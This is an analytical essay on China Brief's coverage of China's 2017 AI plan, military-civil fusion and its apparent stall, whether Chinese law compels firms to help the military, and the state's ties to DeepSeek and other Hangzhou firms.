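# China Brief on China's AI industrial policy and military-civil fusion

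## China Brief and its reading of the 2017 AI plan

China Brief is a periodical on China's politics, economy, technology and armed forces, published since 2001 by the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank in Washington, D.C. Since 2017 it has often covered Beijing's plans for developing artificial intelligence, and many of its contributors see those plans as a bid for world leadership with military ends. That view can be tested against the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan ("the 2017 plan"), which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017 with goals up to 2030.

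The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party. Dual-use technology, such as software that picks out vehicles in a photograph, has both civilian and military uses. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of sharing technology, money, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the military. The leadership launched it as a national strategy in 2015, according to The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*. Some translators write "civil-military integration" for the same Chinese phrase.

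### The publication and its method

William Geimer, an American lawyer, founded the Jamestown Foundation in 1983, according to its history page, or 1984, according to its *About Us* page. He worked with defectors from the Soviet bloc and helped them publish what they knew about closed societies. The foundation later expanded its coverage to China, Taiwan and terrorism. It is funded by donations from individuals, foundations and corporations, and names the Smith Richardson and Sarah Scaife foundations among its backers. It is small, with revenue of about $620,000 in 2023, 97% of it from contributions, and expenses of $1.61 million, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Jamestown Foundation*. Its directors that year included Philip Breedlove, a retired general who had commanded NATO's forces in Europe, and Michael Vickers, a former head of intelligence at the Pentagon.

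China Brief's contributors are staff and outsiders, including former officials and officers, journalists, academics, and analysts from other think tanks. The Jamestown Foundation describes its work as monitoring "U.S. rivals", and it lists the importance of military-civil fusion among the developments its analysts got right. Some of the foundation's reputation therefore depends on the subject, but that is no reason to dismiss what its analysts write about it.

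China Brief articles draw on Chinese government documents, state media and company records, quoting them in Chinese with an English version and giving the outlet and date in the text. For example, *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* (Hope, 2025) traces the label "AI+", the policy of spreading AI through all sectors of the economy and society, from a 2016 action plan through a Shanghai pilot zone in 2019 and Beijing's municipal work report of 2020 to the national work reports of 2024 and 2025. In an article listed in the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* (2025), Matthew Johnson used company records to look for early signs of the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. He found, among other things, that officials had made its Beijing arm one of thirty drafters of a data security standards plan.

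Anyone who reads Chinese can check this kind of work, which is its main strength. But an official document is good evidence of what officials wanted, or wanted others to think they wanted, and fairly poor evidence of what happened next. The conclusions can also depend on how a single word is translated. Johnson (2025) argued that the Party's idea of "frontier" AI had always included artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. His evidence was a phrase in the 2017 plan that he translated as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017), the standard English version, translates what appears to be the same phrase as "common AI data models and theories". The Chinese word *tongyong* can mean either "general" or "common", so Johnson's translation is a fair one.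 But the phrase comes last in the first entry of a box of eight research topics, which is weak evidence that AGI was already a goal of the state in 2017.

### What is in the plan

Translators at DigiChina, a project that translates and analyzes Chinese digital policy, had the full 2017 AI plan in English within two weeks of its release on July 20. The State Council begins the plan by explaining why China needs one. It says AI has become a focus of international competition, bears on national security, is a new source of growth for a slowing economy, and can help with an aging population, health care and pollution. It also admits that China lacks major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

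The goals come in three stages, each with a target for the size of the AI industry:

| Year | Standing China should have reached | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the advanced world level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications world-leading; China the world's primary AI innovation center | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

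The core-industry targets imply growth of about 21% a year for a decade. At the exchange rate used in news reports at the time, the targets were roughly $22 billion, $59 billion and $148 billion. These figures are targets for the size of an industry, most of it private, not a state budget.

The plan's 2025 goal is world leadership in only "some technologies and applications"; leadership across the field is the goal for 2030, the date the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also gives. Some coverage gives 2025 for overall leadership, including Reuters' *China aims to become world leader in AI, challenges US dominance* (2017), published two days after the plan's release. Where a later article, in China Brief or elsewhere, gives 2025 as the leadership date, the correct date is 2030.

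One of the plan's four principles is that the market should dominate. Companies choose the technical route and take the main part in setting product standards, while the government handles planning and guidance, policy support, security, market regulation and ethical rules. Public funding is meant to guide investment, and the market is meant to supply most of the money. Another principle, however, relies on the socialist system's ability to concentrate forces on major undertakings. The drafters did not explain which principle should take priority when the two conflict.

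Six main tasks follow:

1. Build up AI science, from basic theory and shared technology to research platforms and training.
2. Develop a "smart economy", with AI in manufacturing, farming, logistics, finance and commerce.
3. Build an "intelligent society", with AI in schools, hospitals, elder care, courts, transport and policing.
4. Strengthen military-civil fusion in AI.
5. Build infrastructure, including 5G networks, data resources and supercomputing centers.
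6. Launch major state research projects in AI.

The fourth task is a single paragraph, ten sentences long in English. It calls for research institutes, universities, companies and the military industry to set up regular channels of communication, and for AI to support command decisions, "military deduction" (war-gaming) and defense equipment. It also calls for civilian researchers to join major defense projects and for defense AI to be put to civilian use. The paragraph contains no yuan figures or deadlines. The tasks on the economy and society, by contrast, run to many pages and include details such as smart orchards, parcel sorting and wearable health monitors.

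Counting paragraphs understates the military part of the plan. Its guiding ideology includes merging AI with "the economy, society and national defense", and the goals for 2025 and 2030 list defense alongside manufacturing and other civilian fields. The most consequential mention is easy to miss because it comes under the first task, which looks purely scientific. There the plan calls for military and civilian users to share "all kinds of platforms", including supercomputing centers, test data sets and support systems for drones. On paper, this opens much of what the state builds for civilian research to the PLA.

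The plan's third task covers policing, including video analysis, biometric identification and "intelligent security and police products". The drafters hope AI will help the authorities track changes in "group cognition" and so keep society stable. These uses involve state power over the population, so they are neither military nor comparable to civilian uses in hospitals and orchards.

Overall, the 2017 AI plan is a civilian economic plan with a standing instruction to share the results with the military. Not all China Brief articles have stressed that instruction. In 2025, for example, Hope described the plan by its applications in health care, finance, manufacturing, education and security.

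### Kania's "Technological Entanglement?"

Elsa Kania, then an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, was one of the plan's four translators. Her article "Technological Entanglement? — Artificial Intelligence in the U.S.-China Relationship" appeared in the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief on December 22, 2017. The four-page article is more careful than a summary makes it sound.

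Kania began with the plan's language of rivalry, quoting its description of AI as a focal point of international competition and its aim of making China the "premier AI innovation center" by 2030. She set this beside the new US National Security Strategy, released four days earlier, in which the White House called China a strategic competitor and promised to prioritize emerging technologies. Her quotations are accurate, but the line on competition comes from the plan's opening, and she gives much less attention to the passages on growth and public services that follow it there.

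Kania then turned to the close business ties between the two countries. Between 2012 and mid-2017, investors based in China had put $19 billion into US technology companies across 641 deals. American private equity firms had helped ByteDance, the company behind the news app Toutiao, raise at least $3.1 billion. Baidu, Tencent and Huawei were setting up laboratories or research partnerships in the United States, and Google had just opened an AI laboratory in China. She granted that both sides could gain from these ties, but wrote that the Chinese state could exploit them for its own plans and had already done so.

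Kania based the military part of her argument on military-civil fusion. She expected a "high degree of linkage between civilian and military advances" to set Chinese AI apart. She cited the plan's paragraph on fusion and the Central Fusion Commission, the Party body that Xi Jinping has headed since its creation in early 2017. She concluded that the commission's official involvement "confirms PLA involvement" and a focus on military applications within the national agenda.

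The plan's chapter on organization does not mention the commission. It puts a Party and government group on science reform in overall charge and leaves the daily work to an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology. Kania gives no separate source for her sentence about the commission. The nearest source cited in the article is an official report from November 2017 on how the government was starting to carry out the plan.

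Her conclusion about the PLA still holds up on other evidence. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), an essay by two DigiChina analysts, lists the bodies behind the plan and counts three PLA organizations in the ministry's implementation office. It also lists the 27 members of the plan's advisory committee, including one from the PLA, one from the PLA-run National University of Defense Technology and five from technology companies. The PLA therefore had a say from the start in a program under the science ministry, which is less influence than it would have had if the program had been built around its needs.

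Kania's last step joins two kinds of entanglement. American firms have ties to Chinese firms, and Chinese firms have ties, by design, to the state and possibly the PLA. Work between the two private sectors could therefore end up supporting "state or even military objectives". She pointed out that Beijing was encouraging its AI companies to "go out" by buying foreign firms, investing in them and opening laboratories abroad, and the plan does contain exactly that encouragement. (It also invites foreign companies to open research centers in China.)

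Kania's warning that AI technology could pass from American partners through Chinese companies to the PLA is reasonable, but she would need a case to show that it had happened, and she named none. She supported the first step, from American partners to Chinese companies, with deal counts and dollar figures. For the second, from those companies to the PLA, she had a policy document and a list of official bodies. Her argument therefore depends on whether military-civil fusion works in practice, which nobody could have known five months after the plan came out.

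She seems to have been aware of this, writing that it would be "overly simplistic" to tie all Chinese investment in the United States to state or military aims, but equally wrong to ignore the risk. She advised Washington to re-examine ties that let China exploit American openness, but to keep that openness, because the ability to attract talent from around the world was a key American advantage.

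CNAS's *Tech entanglement* (2018) repeated the article's theme two months later and added that some of the Chinese partners of US firms had military connections. In July 2018, a journal of Taiwan's defense ministry printed a full Chinese translation of the article, Kania (2018), *美「中」的人工智慧科技競爭* ("US–China competition in AI technology"). The translated headline dropped the original's question mark and its reference to entanglement. CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) recounts how military-civil fusion went from a specialist topic in Washington to a subject of speeches by the vice president and the secretary of state, who used it to justify a broad range of policies.

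### The translators' view

The DigiChina team published its own commentary with the translation, and its emphasis is quite different. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) is made up of separately authored sections. In his, Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the Leiden Asia Centre, wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot" because it lacked a single clear objective. He compared it to a child's list for Santa, with little on how to achieve its goals beyond spending money. He thought some passages were there only to keep rival parts of the bureaucracy happy. Military modernization was "only one goal among others", which included managing health care costs in an aging country and improving transport in big cities. Creemers expected considerable resources to follow, but he thought it was a mistake to read the plan as a ploy for world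 domination, since Chinese planners were mainly occupied with problems at home.

If Creemers is right about the padding, the plan is hard to interpret phrase by phrase. A sentence on defense might be a firm instruction, or it might be there because the PLA had to sign off on the draft. The sentences on elder care are equally uncertain, so the padding does not favor the civilian reading either. Budgets, contracts and records of who did what can help show which sentences were firm instructions.

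Paul Triolo and Graham Webster asked who stood to gain from the plan. They saw the influence of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was in decline and had linked AI to nearly every other science program it could find. They doubted that government scientists and planners would really lead Chinese AI, because private companies held the data and could pay for the best people. They thought China would probably be among the world leaders in several applications by 2030, though perhaps not because of a government plan.

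The New America essay makes this case at greater length. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had been investing in AI since well before July 2017. When the science ministry put them on an official "National Team" that November, it assigned them work they were already doing. The government was "riding a wave" of private development. The analysts expected state money to matter most in basic theory and advanced chips, where firms had fallen short on their own, but they were doubtful even there. They thought earlier national pushes on the internet of things (2008) and big data (2013) had petered out.

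Kania would not have disputed most of this, since her China Brief article also called the dynamism of private companies a key impetus for Chinese AI. Any disagreement is over how much the state could redirect an industry it had not created. The military reading is still plausible even though private firms lead, because the PLA has more reason to want fusion if the best AI is in private hands. The New America analysts likewise described the PLA's main interest as getting private-sector innovations into military use quickly. But their history weakens the idea that Beijing designed the industry from the start with the PLA in mind.

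In her part of the August 2017 commentary, Kania wrote that repurposing AI breakthroughs across civilian and military domains would "not necessarily be straightforward". The December article does not repeat that caution. In testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Kania (2023) still expected fusion to stay at the core of the PLA's modernization. She thought the Party's capacity to mobilize resources for it "may be unique", and described a system in which central guidance sets the direction and incentives for a range of local initiatives.

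## How military-civil fusion was meant to work, and what became of it

Kania's warning depended on whether military-civil fusion would work in practice. Lorand Laskai, then a research associate at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, examined that question in two China Brief articles in 2018. In *Civil-Military Fusion and the PLA’s Pursuit of Dominance in Emerging Technologies*, he wrote that the PLA had traditionally dealt with large state-owned firms, while private companies were developing most of the new technology it wanted. Chinese leaders since Deng Xiaoping had tried to bring the two together, with limited success, but Laskai thought this attempt was more serious and better funded.

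### The design

The Central Fusion Commission, which Xi heads, first met in June 2017. Xi put Zhang Gaoli, a vice premier, in charge of its daily work, although such jobs usually go to someone more junior. In February 2018 the leadership gave the commission power to remove old laws and regulations that hindered fusion. By October 2019 the commission had issued at least 11 policies, according to Levesque (2019), in *Military-Civil Fusion*. One ordered local governments to form their own fusion committees. Another was a strategy outline, which the authorities have never published in full.

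China based much of military-civil fusion on American practice. Chinese state media often reported that 85% of the US military's core technology came from the private sector, and that 80% of its suppliers also sold commercially. In January 2018 a study group at the State Council's research center published a paper on how laws such as the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 had helped America's dual-use industries grow. The PLA began to hold technology contests like those of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2017 it also set up a small unit in Shenzhen to find commercial technology quickly. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) wrote that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had probably inspired it.

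For private companies, military-civil fusion was meant to make military contracts easier to get. To help companies find out what the PLA wanted, its equipment department launched a procurement website in 2015 and opened more than 2,000 projects to private bidders in April 2017. Companies also needed four certificates, which were slow and expensive to get, and regulators later cut the number to three. The policy was also meant to give private companies access to military technology. In March 2017 the equipment department said it would declassify over 3,000 defense patents for private use, the first release since the military patent system began thirty years earlier.

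Local governments were meant to carry out much of the strategy. Party leaders pressed them to treat dual-use industry as a source of growth, and many responded by trying to gather arms makers, research institutes and private firms in one place. Shanghai's Minhang district set up an institute with the Harbin Institute of Technology for fusion projects in AI and robotics. Tianjin opened an AI fusion center that works with the PLA's Academy of Military Science. Kania found many announcements of such projects but wrote that their results were harder to evaluate.

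Officials were fairly frank about the obstacles. In December 2017 Long Hongshan, chief engineer of the agency that oversees the defense industry, listed "four insufficients":

- insufficient planning and coordination from the top
- insufficient opening of the arms industry to outsiders
- insufficient sharing of military resources and information
- insufficient conversion of defense technology to civilian use

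The new commission was meant to address the first of these, and the patents began to address the last two. Opening the arms industry was harder, because it meant taking business from state-owned conglomerates. That month the State Council told them to accept "survival of the fittest". But in their 2021 CNAS brief, *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, Laskai and Kania wrote that Xi seemed to have more or less given up on reforming the conglomerates.

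### How much money?

Fusion looks most impressive when measured by its investment funds. Laskai's second article, *In Drive for Tech Independence, Xi Doubles Down on Civil-Military Fusion* (2018), lists what he calls the top seven and puts their combined size at 362 billion yuan ($56.85 billion).

| Fund | Set up | Stated size (billion yuan) | "Fusion" in its Chinese name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foshan Civil-Military Innovative Industries Fund | September 2017 | 200 | Yes |
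| Central Enterprises National Innovation Investment Fund | July 2017 | 113.9 | No |
| Guohua Civil-Military Fusion Industry Development Fund | August 2016 | 30.2 (first phase) | Yes |
| Shaanxi Civil-Military Fusion Industry Investment Fund | December 2016 | 10 | Yes |
| Chengdu Civil-Military Fusion Industries Development Fund | April 2018 | 5 | Yes |
| Mianyang fund for converting fusion research | September 2016 | 2 | Yes |
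| Military Fusion Electronic and Aerospace Industries Fund | December 2016 | 1.5 | Yes, abbreviated |
| Total | | 362.6 | |

A single fund in the city of Foshan, Guangdong, makes up more than half of the total. The second largest is a general innovation fund for state-owned enterprises. It may well invest in dual-use technology, but Laskai gave no evidence that fusion is its purpose. Without these two funds, the total falls to 48.7 billion yuan, about $7.6 billion at his exchange rate.

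Even that figure is only a stated size, and Laskai warned analysts not to read too much into such figures. By 2021 he and Kania had counted over 35 funds, with an expected total of 447 billion yuan. If their count includes the seven above at the same sizes, the others add only about 85 billion. They found some evidence that funds did not spend all they raised, or overstated how much they had raised. They also wondered whether some funds were simply passing money back to the state-owned arms industry.

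The evidence of actual investment is better for a fund that is not in Laskai's table, the National Military-Civilian Fusion Industry Investment Fund, which dates from 2018. Its largest shareholders are the Ministry of Finance and two state-owned defense companies. By September 2024 it had invested in more than 150 companies, and 99 of those investments were still active, according to The Wire China (2024). So some fusion money did reach companies, but we cannot tell from a count of deals how large they were or how many involved AI.

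### The October 2019 special issue

China Brief published a special issue on military-civil fusion in October 2019. Its four articles were an overview by Greg Levesque, who ran a company that helps firms guard against economic espionage, and pieces on militia units inside companies, shared use of the radio spectrum, and biotechnology. None was mainly about AI. *Editor's Note for Military-Civil Fusion Issue (October 2019)* (Dotson, 2019) left open whether the program would succeed.

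Levesque was more confident, and wrote that implementation was "progressing rapidly". He explained that a country normally has to choose between military and civilian goods, but can have more of both if one investment, in aerospace for example, serves the army and the economy. He called the approach innovative but "still unproven". His evidence for rapid progress was that most provinces had published fusion plans, that at least 36 national-level fusion industrial zones existed, and that governments had announced tens of billions of dollars in funds. (The one fund he named appears to be the Guohua fund in Laskai's table.) None of this evidence shows what the PLA gained from the effort.

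Levesque's main case was Kuang-Chi, a Shenzhen group that makes metamaterials, engineered materials that can help hide ships and aircraft from radar. It is not an AI company. His evidence that it supplies the PLA is good, and includes a contract to make Chinese warships stealthier. He has thinner evidence for his larger claim, that Chinese companies coordinate some of their foreign business with military planners. Kuang-Chi had invested $600 million in HyalRoute, a Singapore-based firm whose cable network appeared to run in or beside a Cambodian naval base that the PLA reportedly had a secret deal to use. In his notes, Levesque called it "likely" that Kuang-Chi controlled HyalRoute, based on media descriptions and a shared executive, and wrote that he could not tell how accurate or current the network maps were. The case shows that coordination was possible and deserved a closer look.

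### Signs of a stall

Each March, Xi addresses the military delegates to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. *Xi Seeks to Reinvigorate Military-Civilian Integration* (2023), by Arthur Ding and Tristan Tang, reports that he mentioned fusion every year from 2013 to 2018 but not from 2019 to 2022. The paper also covers the "innovation demonstration zones", which Xi had wanted as models of every aspect of fusion. These seem to be separate from Levesque's 36 industrial zones and more selective. The government approved a list of demonstration zones in early 2018 but never published it. Ding and Tang, relying on Chinese academic articles, reported that only Guzhenkou, a naval port in Shandong, had won approval, out of more than 20 applicants.

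Guzhenkou's win was surprising, since it only began to develop a defense industry in 2008. It beat candidates including Zhongguancun, Beijing's famous technology district, and Mianyang, the home of China's nuclear weapons laboratory. Ding and Tang suggested that these candidates' existing strengths worked against them. Zhongguancun had grown rich on civilian business, so its officials and companies would have resisted any change that cost them revenue. Mianyang had plenty of defense research, but some of its institutes had the same bureaucratic rank as the city government, so the city could not give them orders or override their budget rules. In Guzhenkou, the navy had needs to meet and there were few vested interests to object.

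This is a plausible guess about the reasons for a secret decision. If it is right, it matters a good deal for AI, because the PLA would hope to find AI in places like Zhongguancun.

Ding and Tang thought the policy had come back by October 2022 under another name, "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". Xi had used the phrase since 2017, and in 2018 he told the military delegates that fusion was a prerequisite for achieving this integration. Ding and Tang read his return to the phrase as a sign that he had put off the goal, since he would have little need to relaunch a policy that had worked.

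Tang's later article, *Xi Struggles to Keep Military Construction Reform on Course at Two Sessions* (2025), weakens part of this evidence. Tang found that the official summaries of Xi's March speeches in 2019 and 2025 overlapped heavily. In both, Xi talked about coordination between military and civilian bodies, bottlenecks, auditing and corruption. So in 2019, the first year of the supposed silence, Xi was still discussing the substance of fusion without using the word. But the overlap strengthens the case that results were poor, because Xi was making the same complaints six years later, and more urgently.

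### Or was it hidden?

In *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), an article for The Diplomat, Ryan Martinson, who writes on China's navy and maritime strategy, argues instead that Beijing stopped talking about fusion because of American pressure but continued it out of public view. In 2020 the Trump administration cited fusion as a reason for barring some Chinese students and banning American investment in certain Chinese companies. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the White House from 2019 to 2021, told The Wire China, "We made it radioactive." By the magazine's count, the term appeared ten times in the 2016 five-year plan and not at all in the 2021 plan.

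Martinson has several kinds of evidence that the policy survived:

- The Party's charter still lists fusion among its seven national strategies, even after a revision in 2022.
- Provincial fusion commissions still exist. Shandong's was at work as recently as 2025.
- An appendix to Guangdong's five-year plan of January 2021 lists a forthcoming plan for the "deep development" of fusion, which the province has never published. Martinson infers that other provinces, and almost certainly the central government, have one too.
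- A laboratory that a civilian marine institute runs with the PLA Navy's submarine academy took "fusion" out of its name and carried on with its research, which includes underwater gliders that listen for submarines.

The charter is the weakest evidence, since a slogan can stay in a document long after people stop acting on it. The laboratory is much stronger evidence because its work continued. The Wire China similarly found that at least 18 listed firms with money from the national fusion fund had deleted the word "fusion" from the fund's name in their shareholder reports, or replaced the characters with asterisks, even though the fund was still an investor. None of these examples is specifically about AI, though, and Martinson's are mostly maritime.

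American pressure, the motive Martinson proposes, also explains the term's disappearance from 2020 onward much better than it explains the first omission. Xi first left fusion out of his March speech in 2019, seven months before the speech by Vice President Mike Pence that Martinson quotes as an example of the pressure. The government's annual work report still used the term that March.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

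The same puzzle came up with the current plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030. The Party's Central Committee published its proposals in October 2025, and the legislature approved a longer outline in March 2026. In *China Brief Volume 25, Issue 22* (2025), Hope, the periodical's editor, wrote that the proposals "double[d] down" on military-civil fusion. A month earlier, Johnson (2025), in *A Five-Year Plan for Managed Confrontation*, had described the plan as the culmination of a decade-long effort to fuse economic planning with security strategy. Yet Martinson notes that the March outline does not contain the term "military-civil fusion".

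This was probably not a retreat between October and March. None of the phrases that Hope quoted contains the term either. They describe reforms that cross military and civilian lines, and productive forces and combat capabilities that reinforce each other. Marcrum (2026) compared the two documents in *Decoding China's 15th Five-Year Plan* and found that much of the outline copies the proposals word for word. The three major changes he identified are all about foreign affairs.

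The outline still contains the substance of fusion. Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* (2026), reads a whole section of it as being about fusion and points to a new promise of "green channels", or fast-track routes, for civilian technology into the PLA. But he adds that the fusion passages largely repeat earlier language. As Kania pointed out in her testimony, the 2021 plan had already called for joint military and civilian planning in AI, quantum technology and other fields. The outline is therefore more fairly described as continuing fusion than as doubling down on it. The label "fusion" for these passages now usually comes from analysts rather than the drafters.

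The evidence is mixed on whether fusion stalled or continued out of public view. The term's disappearance from official documents fits either explanation. So does the unpublished list of demonstration zones, which Ding and Tang took as a sign of stagnation but which fits Martinson's account just as well. The working commissions and the disguised investor suggest that the policy continued, since they would make little sense if Beijing had dropped it. The complaints and low participation suggest a stall. In March 2019, before the term had vanished from official documents, the PLA's own newspaper warned that private participation was slow or even stalling in some regions. Chinese experts estimated that year that only 2% of private high-tech firms did any defense work, mostly in supporting roles, up from under 1% in 2010. Tang also reads the green channels of 2026 as a hint that the ordinary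 channels still do not work well.

Martinson shows that the policy still exists, while Ding and Tang show that it had trouble delivering. These findings are compatible, since a government can conceal a program that is going badly, and this one is probably both concealed and going badly. Assessing how badly would require procurement records, because it cannot be judged from official vocabulary.

### Does Chinese law compel firms to take part?

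As part of the American campaign against fusion, Pence said in October 2019 that "by law and presidential fiat" all companies in China, including foreign ones, must share their technologies with the military. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said in January 2020 that they must do so "under penalty of law". If this were true, it would hardly matter how well the funds and zones worked, because the PLA could take the technology it wanted.

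Kania and Laskai write in their CNAS brief that they looked for such a law and did not find one. The investor Peter Thiel had cited a constitutional amendment, but he seems to have meant the Party's charter, which binds only Party members and merely lists fusion among the strategies they should pursue. The legislature put a fusion law on its agenda in 2012 and had a draft by 2018, but it did not become law. Chinese experts complained that the lack of a law was holding fusion back.

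Other laws come closer to requiring companies to hand over technology. The National Defense Law of 1997 allows the state to punish anyone who refuses "national defense obligations", and the National Security Law of 2015 gives every company a duty to safeguard national security. Officials could use such vague provisions to pressure a firm, but neither law states that duty explicitly. The claim is even weaker for foreign companies, because under the rules Kania and Laskai described, a company with foreign investors could not get the licenses it needed to take part fully in fusion.

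The best argument on the other side rests on the party's power rather than on the law. Tobin told The Wire China that China has a Leninist system "where the party is above the law", so a firm cannot refuse the way an American one can. Emily Weinstein of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, made a related point in a 2021 article, quoting a former senior CIA official who said that companies such as Tencent help China's security services whenever the services need it.

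Kania and Laskai accepted that the state could force a company to give up a particular technology without any law, but doubted that it could run a defense industry that way. A modern weapon has tens of thousands of parts from thousands of suppliers, who must cooperate for years, and Chinese companies are good at stalling. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi handed it over on paper, which made it much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for its credit-scoring program. This was before 2021, and they noted that Xi was already tightening the Party's hold through committees inside companies and control over finance.

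Pence and Pompeo were therefore wrong about the law, and wrong to suggest that every firm routinely shares its technology. They were closer to the truth about what could happen to a single firm that had something the PLA badly wanted. Otherwise, Chinese policy has relied mainly on incentives.

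## How the state steers AI firms and laboratories

The incentives for AI companies include official titles, tax breaks, subsidized computing and access to senior leaders. China Brief's contributors have examined these incentives most closely at DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money. In January 2025 the company released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and, by the company's account, cost far less to train. American technology stocks soon lost about a trillion dollars, and analysts began examining the state's role in DeepSeek's rise.

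### DeepSeek's ties to the state

The Jamestown Foundation's China Brief published three articles on the question within two months. *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* presents Johnson's search of company records. In *China Brief Volume 25 Issue 3* (2025), independent analyst Matthew Gabriel Cazel Brazil looked at Liang's university years and the company's surroundings. *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons*, by Jamestown fellow Sunny Cheung and C. Ho, covers Hangzhou's industrial policy.

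| Tie | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| The science ministry named a High-Flyer affiliate a "high-tech enterprise" | 2020 and 2023 | Johnson |
| Hangzhou named the same affiliate an "innovative medium and small enterprise" | 2023 | Johnson |
| DeepSeek's Beijing arm helped draft a national data security standard | 2023 | Johnson |
| Liang attended a forum held by Premier Li Qiang | January 2025 | Johnson |
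| Liang's apparent mentor at Zhejiang University did some research with military uses | From about 2010 | Brazil |
| Hangzhou has a state-backed technology corridor and AI laboratory | From 2017 | Brazil |
| Local governments subsidize technology startups | From 2010 | Cheung and Ho |

None of these authors named a grant, contract or investment that DeepSeek itself had received from the state.

Johnson listed the "high-tech enterprise" title among his indicators of ties to the Party-state. It makes a company eligible for tax breaks, funding, help with recruitment and exports, and government procurement. But 13,191 companies in Zhejiang alone received it in 2023, according to Johnson's endnote. *High-tech drives nation's innovation capabilities* (Li 2025) quotes the science minister as saying that more than 500,000 companies across China held it in 2024, 83% more than in 2020. So nobody could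 have used the title to identify the company that was about to produce R1. Hangzhou's own award was a little more selective, but 1,273 other companies also received it.

The drafting seat is a rarer distinction, since the standard, which covers automated decisions that use personal data, had only thirty main drafters. Johnson's source is dated March 2023, two months before he says the Beijing arm existed, so the company presumably joined the list later. A seat like this shows that officials thought the company competent and gives it some say over the rules, but it has little to do with training a language model.

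Brazil's evidence on the university is weaker. Xiang Zhiyu, apparently Liang's mentor, published a paper with him in 2011 on helping a camera follow a moving target. Most of Xiang's work is on self-driving vehicles in cities, but he also has papers and patents on drone swarms and on tracking ground targets from the air. Brazil did not claim that Liang worked on any of the military projects. One student paper on cameras, published twelve years before DeepSeek existed, is weak evidence of a link between the company and the PLA.

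Some people online guessed that the Chinese Academy of Sciences was behind DeepSeek, partly because one of the academy's institutes is on the same street as DeepSeek's Beijing office. Johnson wrote that no available evidence confirmed this, and called the role of official recognition in the company's rise "debatable".

The dates suggest that state recognition played a small part in DeepSeek's success. High-Flyer spent 200 million yuan on computing in 2019 and another 1 billion yuan in 2021, building up a stock of roughly 10,000 advanced chips before American export controls, according to Nye and Sun (2026), in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment*. That stock mattered far more than any of the titles. The tax status came before DeepSeek's success and may have saved High-Flyer some money. But Liang was at the premier's forum because DeepSeek was already doing well. The forum took place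 on the day DeepSeek released R1, weeks after it had published V3, the model R1 was based on.

State money came later still. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, which closed in June 2026 (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). Liang led the round himself and kept control (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). State investors supplied only about 2% of that round. In October they supplied about 27% of a second round of 105.5 billion yuan, according to a summary by the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Company registration records confirm that the new investors include the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*).

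DeepSeek now has much closer ties to the state than anyone could show in early 2025. These ties are relevant to its future but cannot explain R1.

### Hangzhou's "six little dragons"

Cheung and Ho claimed more broadly that decades of local support "underpin the successes" of six Hangzhou companies. These "six little dragons" are DeepSeek, the video game developer Game Science, the robot makers Unitree and DEEP Robotics, the design software company Manycore, and BrainCo, which makes devices that read brain signals.

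China Brief's evidence of local government support is strongest for Unitree. The company received help from Project Eagle, a city program that began in 2010 and supported 1,000 startups in its first five years. Unitree probably also benefited from its home district, which spends at least 15% of its budget on high-tech industries. Game Science's district offered companies like it up to three years of free or cheaper rent. China Brief had no comparable evidence for DeepSeek and acknowledged in an endnote that the company's most important operations are probably in Beijing.

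Cheung and Ho also described the "chain leader" system that Zhejiang adopted in 2019. For each supply chain, a leading local company acts as "chain master" and coordinates the market, while a senior official or the head of an industry association acts as "chain leader" and speaks up for the industry. Cheung and Ho saw this as extending the Party-state's control over supply chains. They may be right, but they gave no example of a chain leader changing what an AI company did, and an official whose job is to speak up for an industry can end up working for its companies as much as directing them.

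Showing that the subsidies caused the six companies' success would require comparing them with similar companies that got no help, and with the many that got help and failed. Project Eagle backed a thousand startups, and Cheung and Ho could identify only one of the six among them. The evidence is weak, but it seems likely that local policy made Hangzhou a better place to start a technology company, and much less likely that officials picked these six.

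### Who controls the computing power?

The state has a stronger hold over computing. Under a plan called Eastern Data, Western Computing, several agencies steer data centers toward eight national hubs, many in remote places suited to energy-intensive work. In an article listed in the Jamestown Foundation's 2025 snapshot of its AI coverage, Andrew Stokols expected the plan to produce a resilient system, though probably not one that would rival America's.

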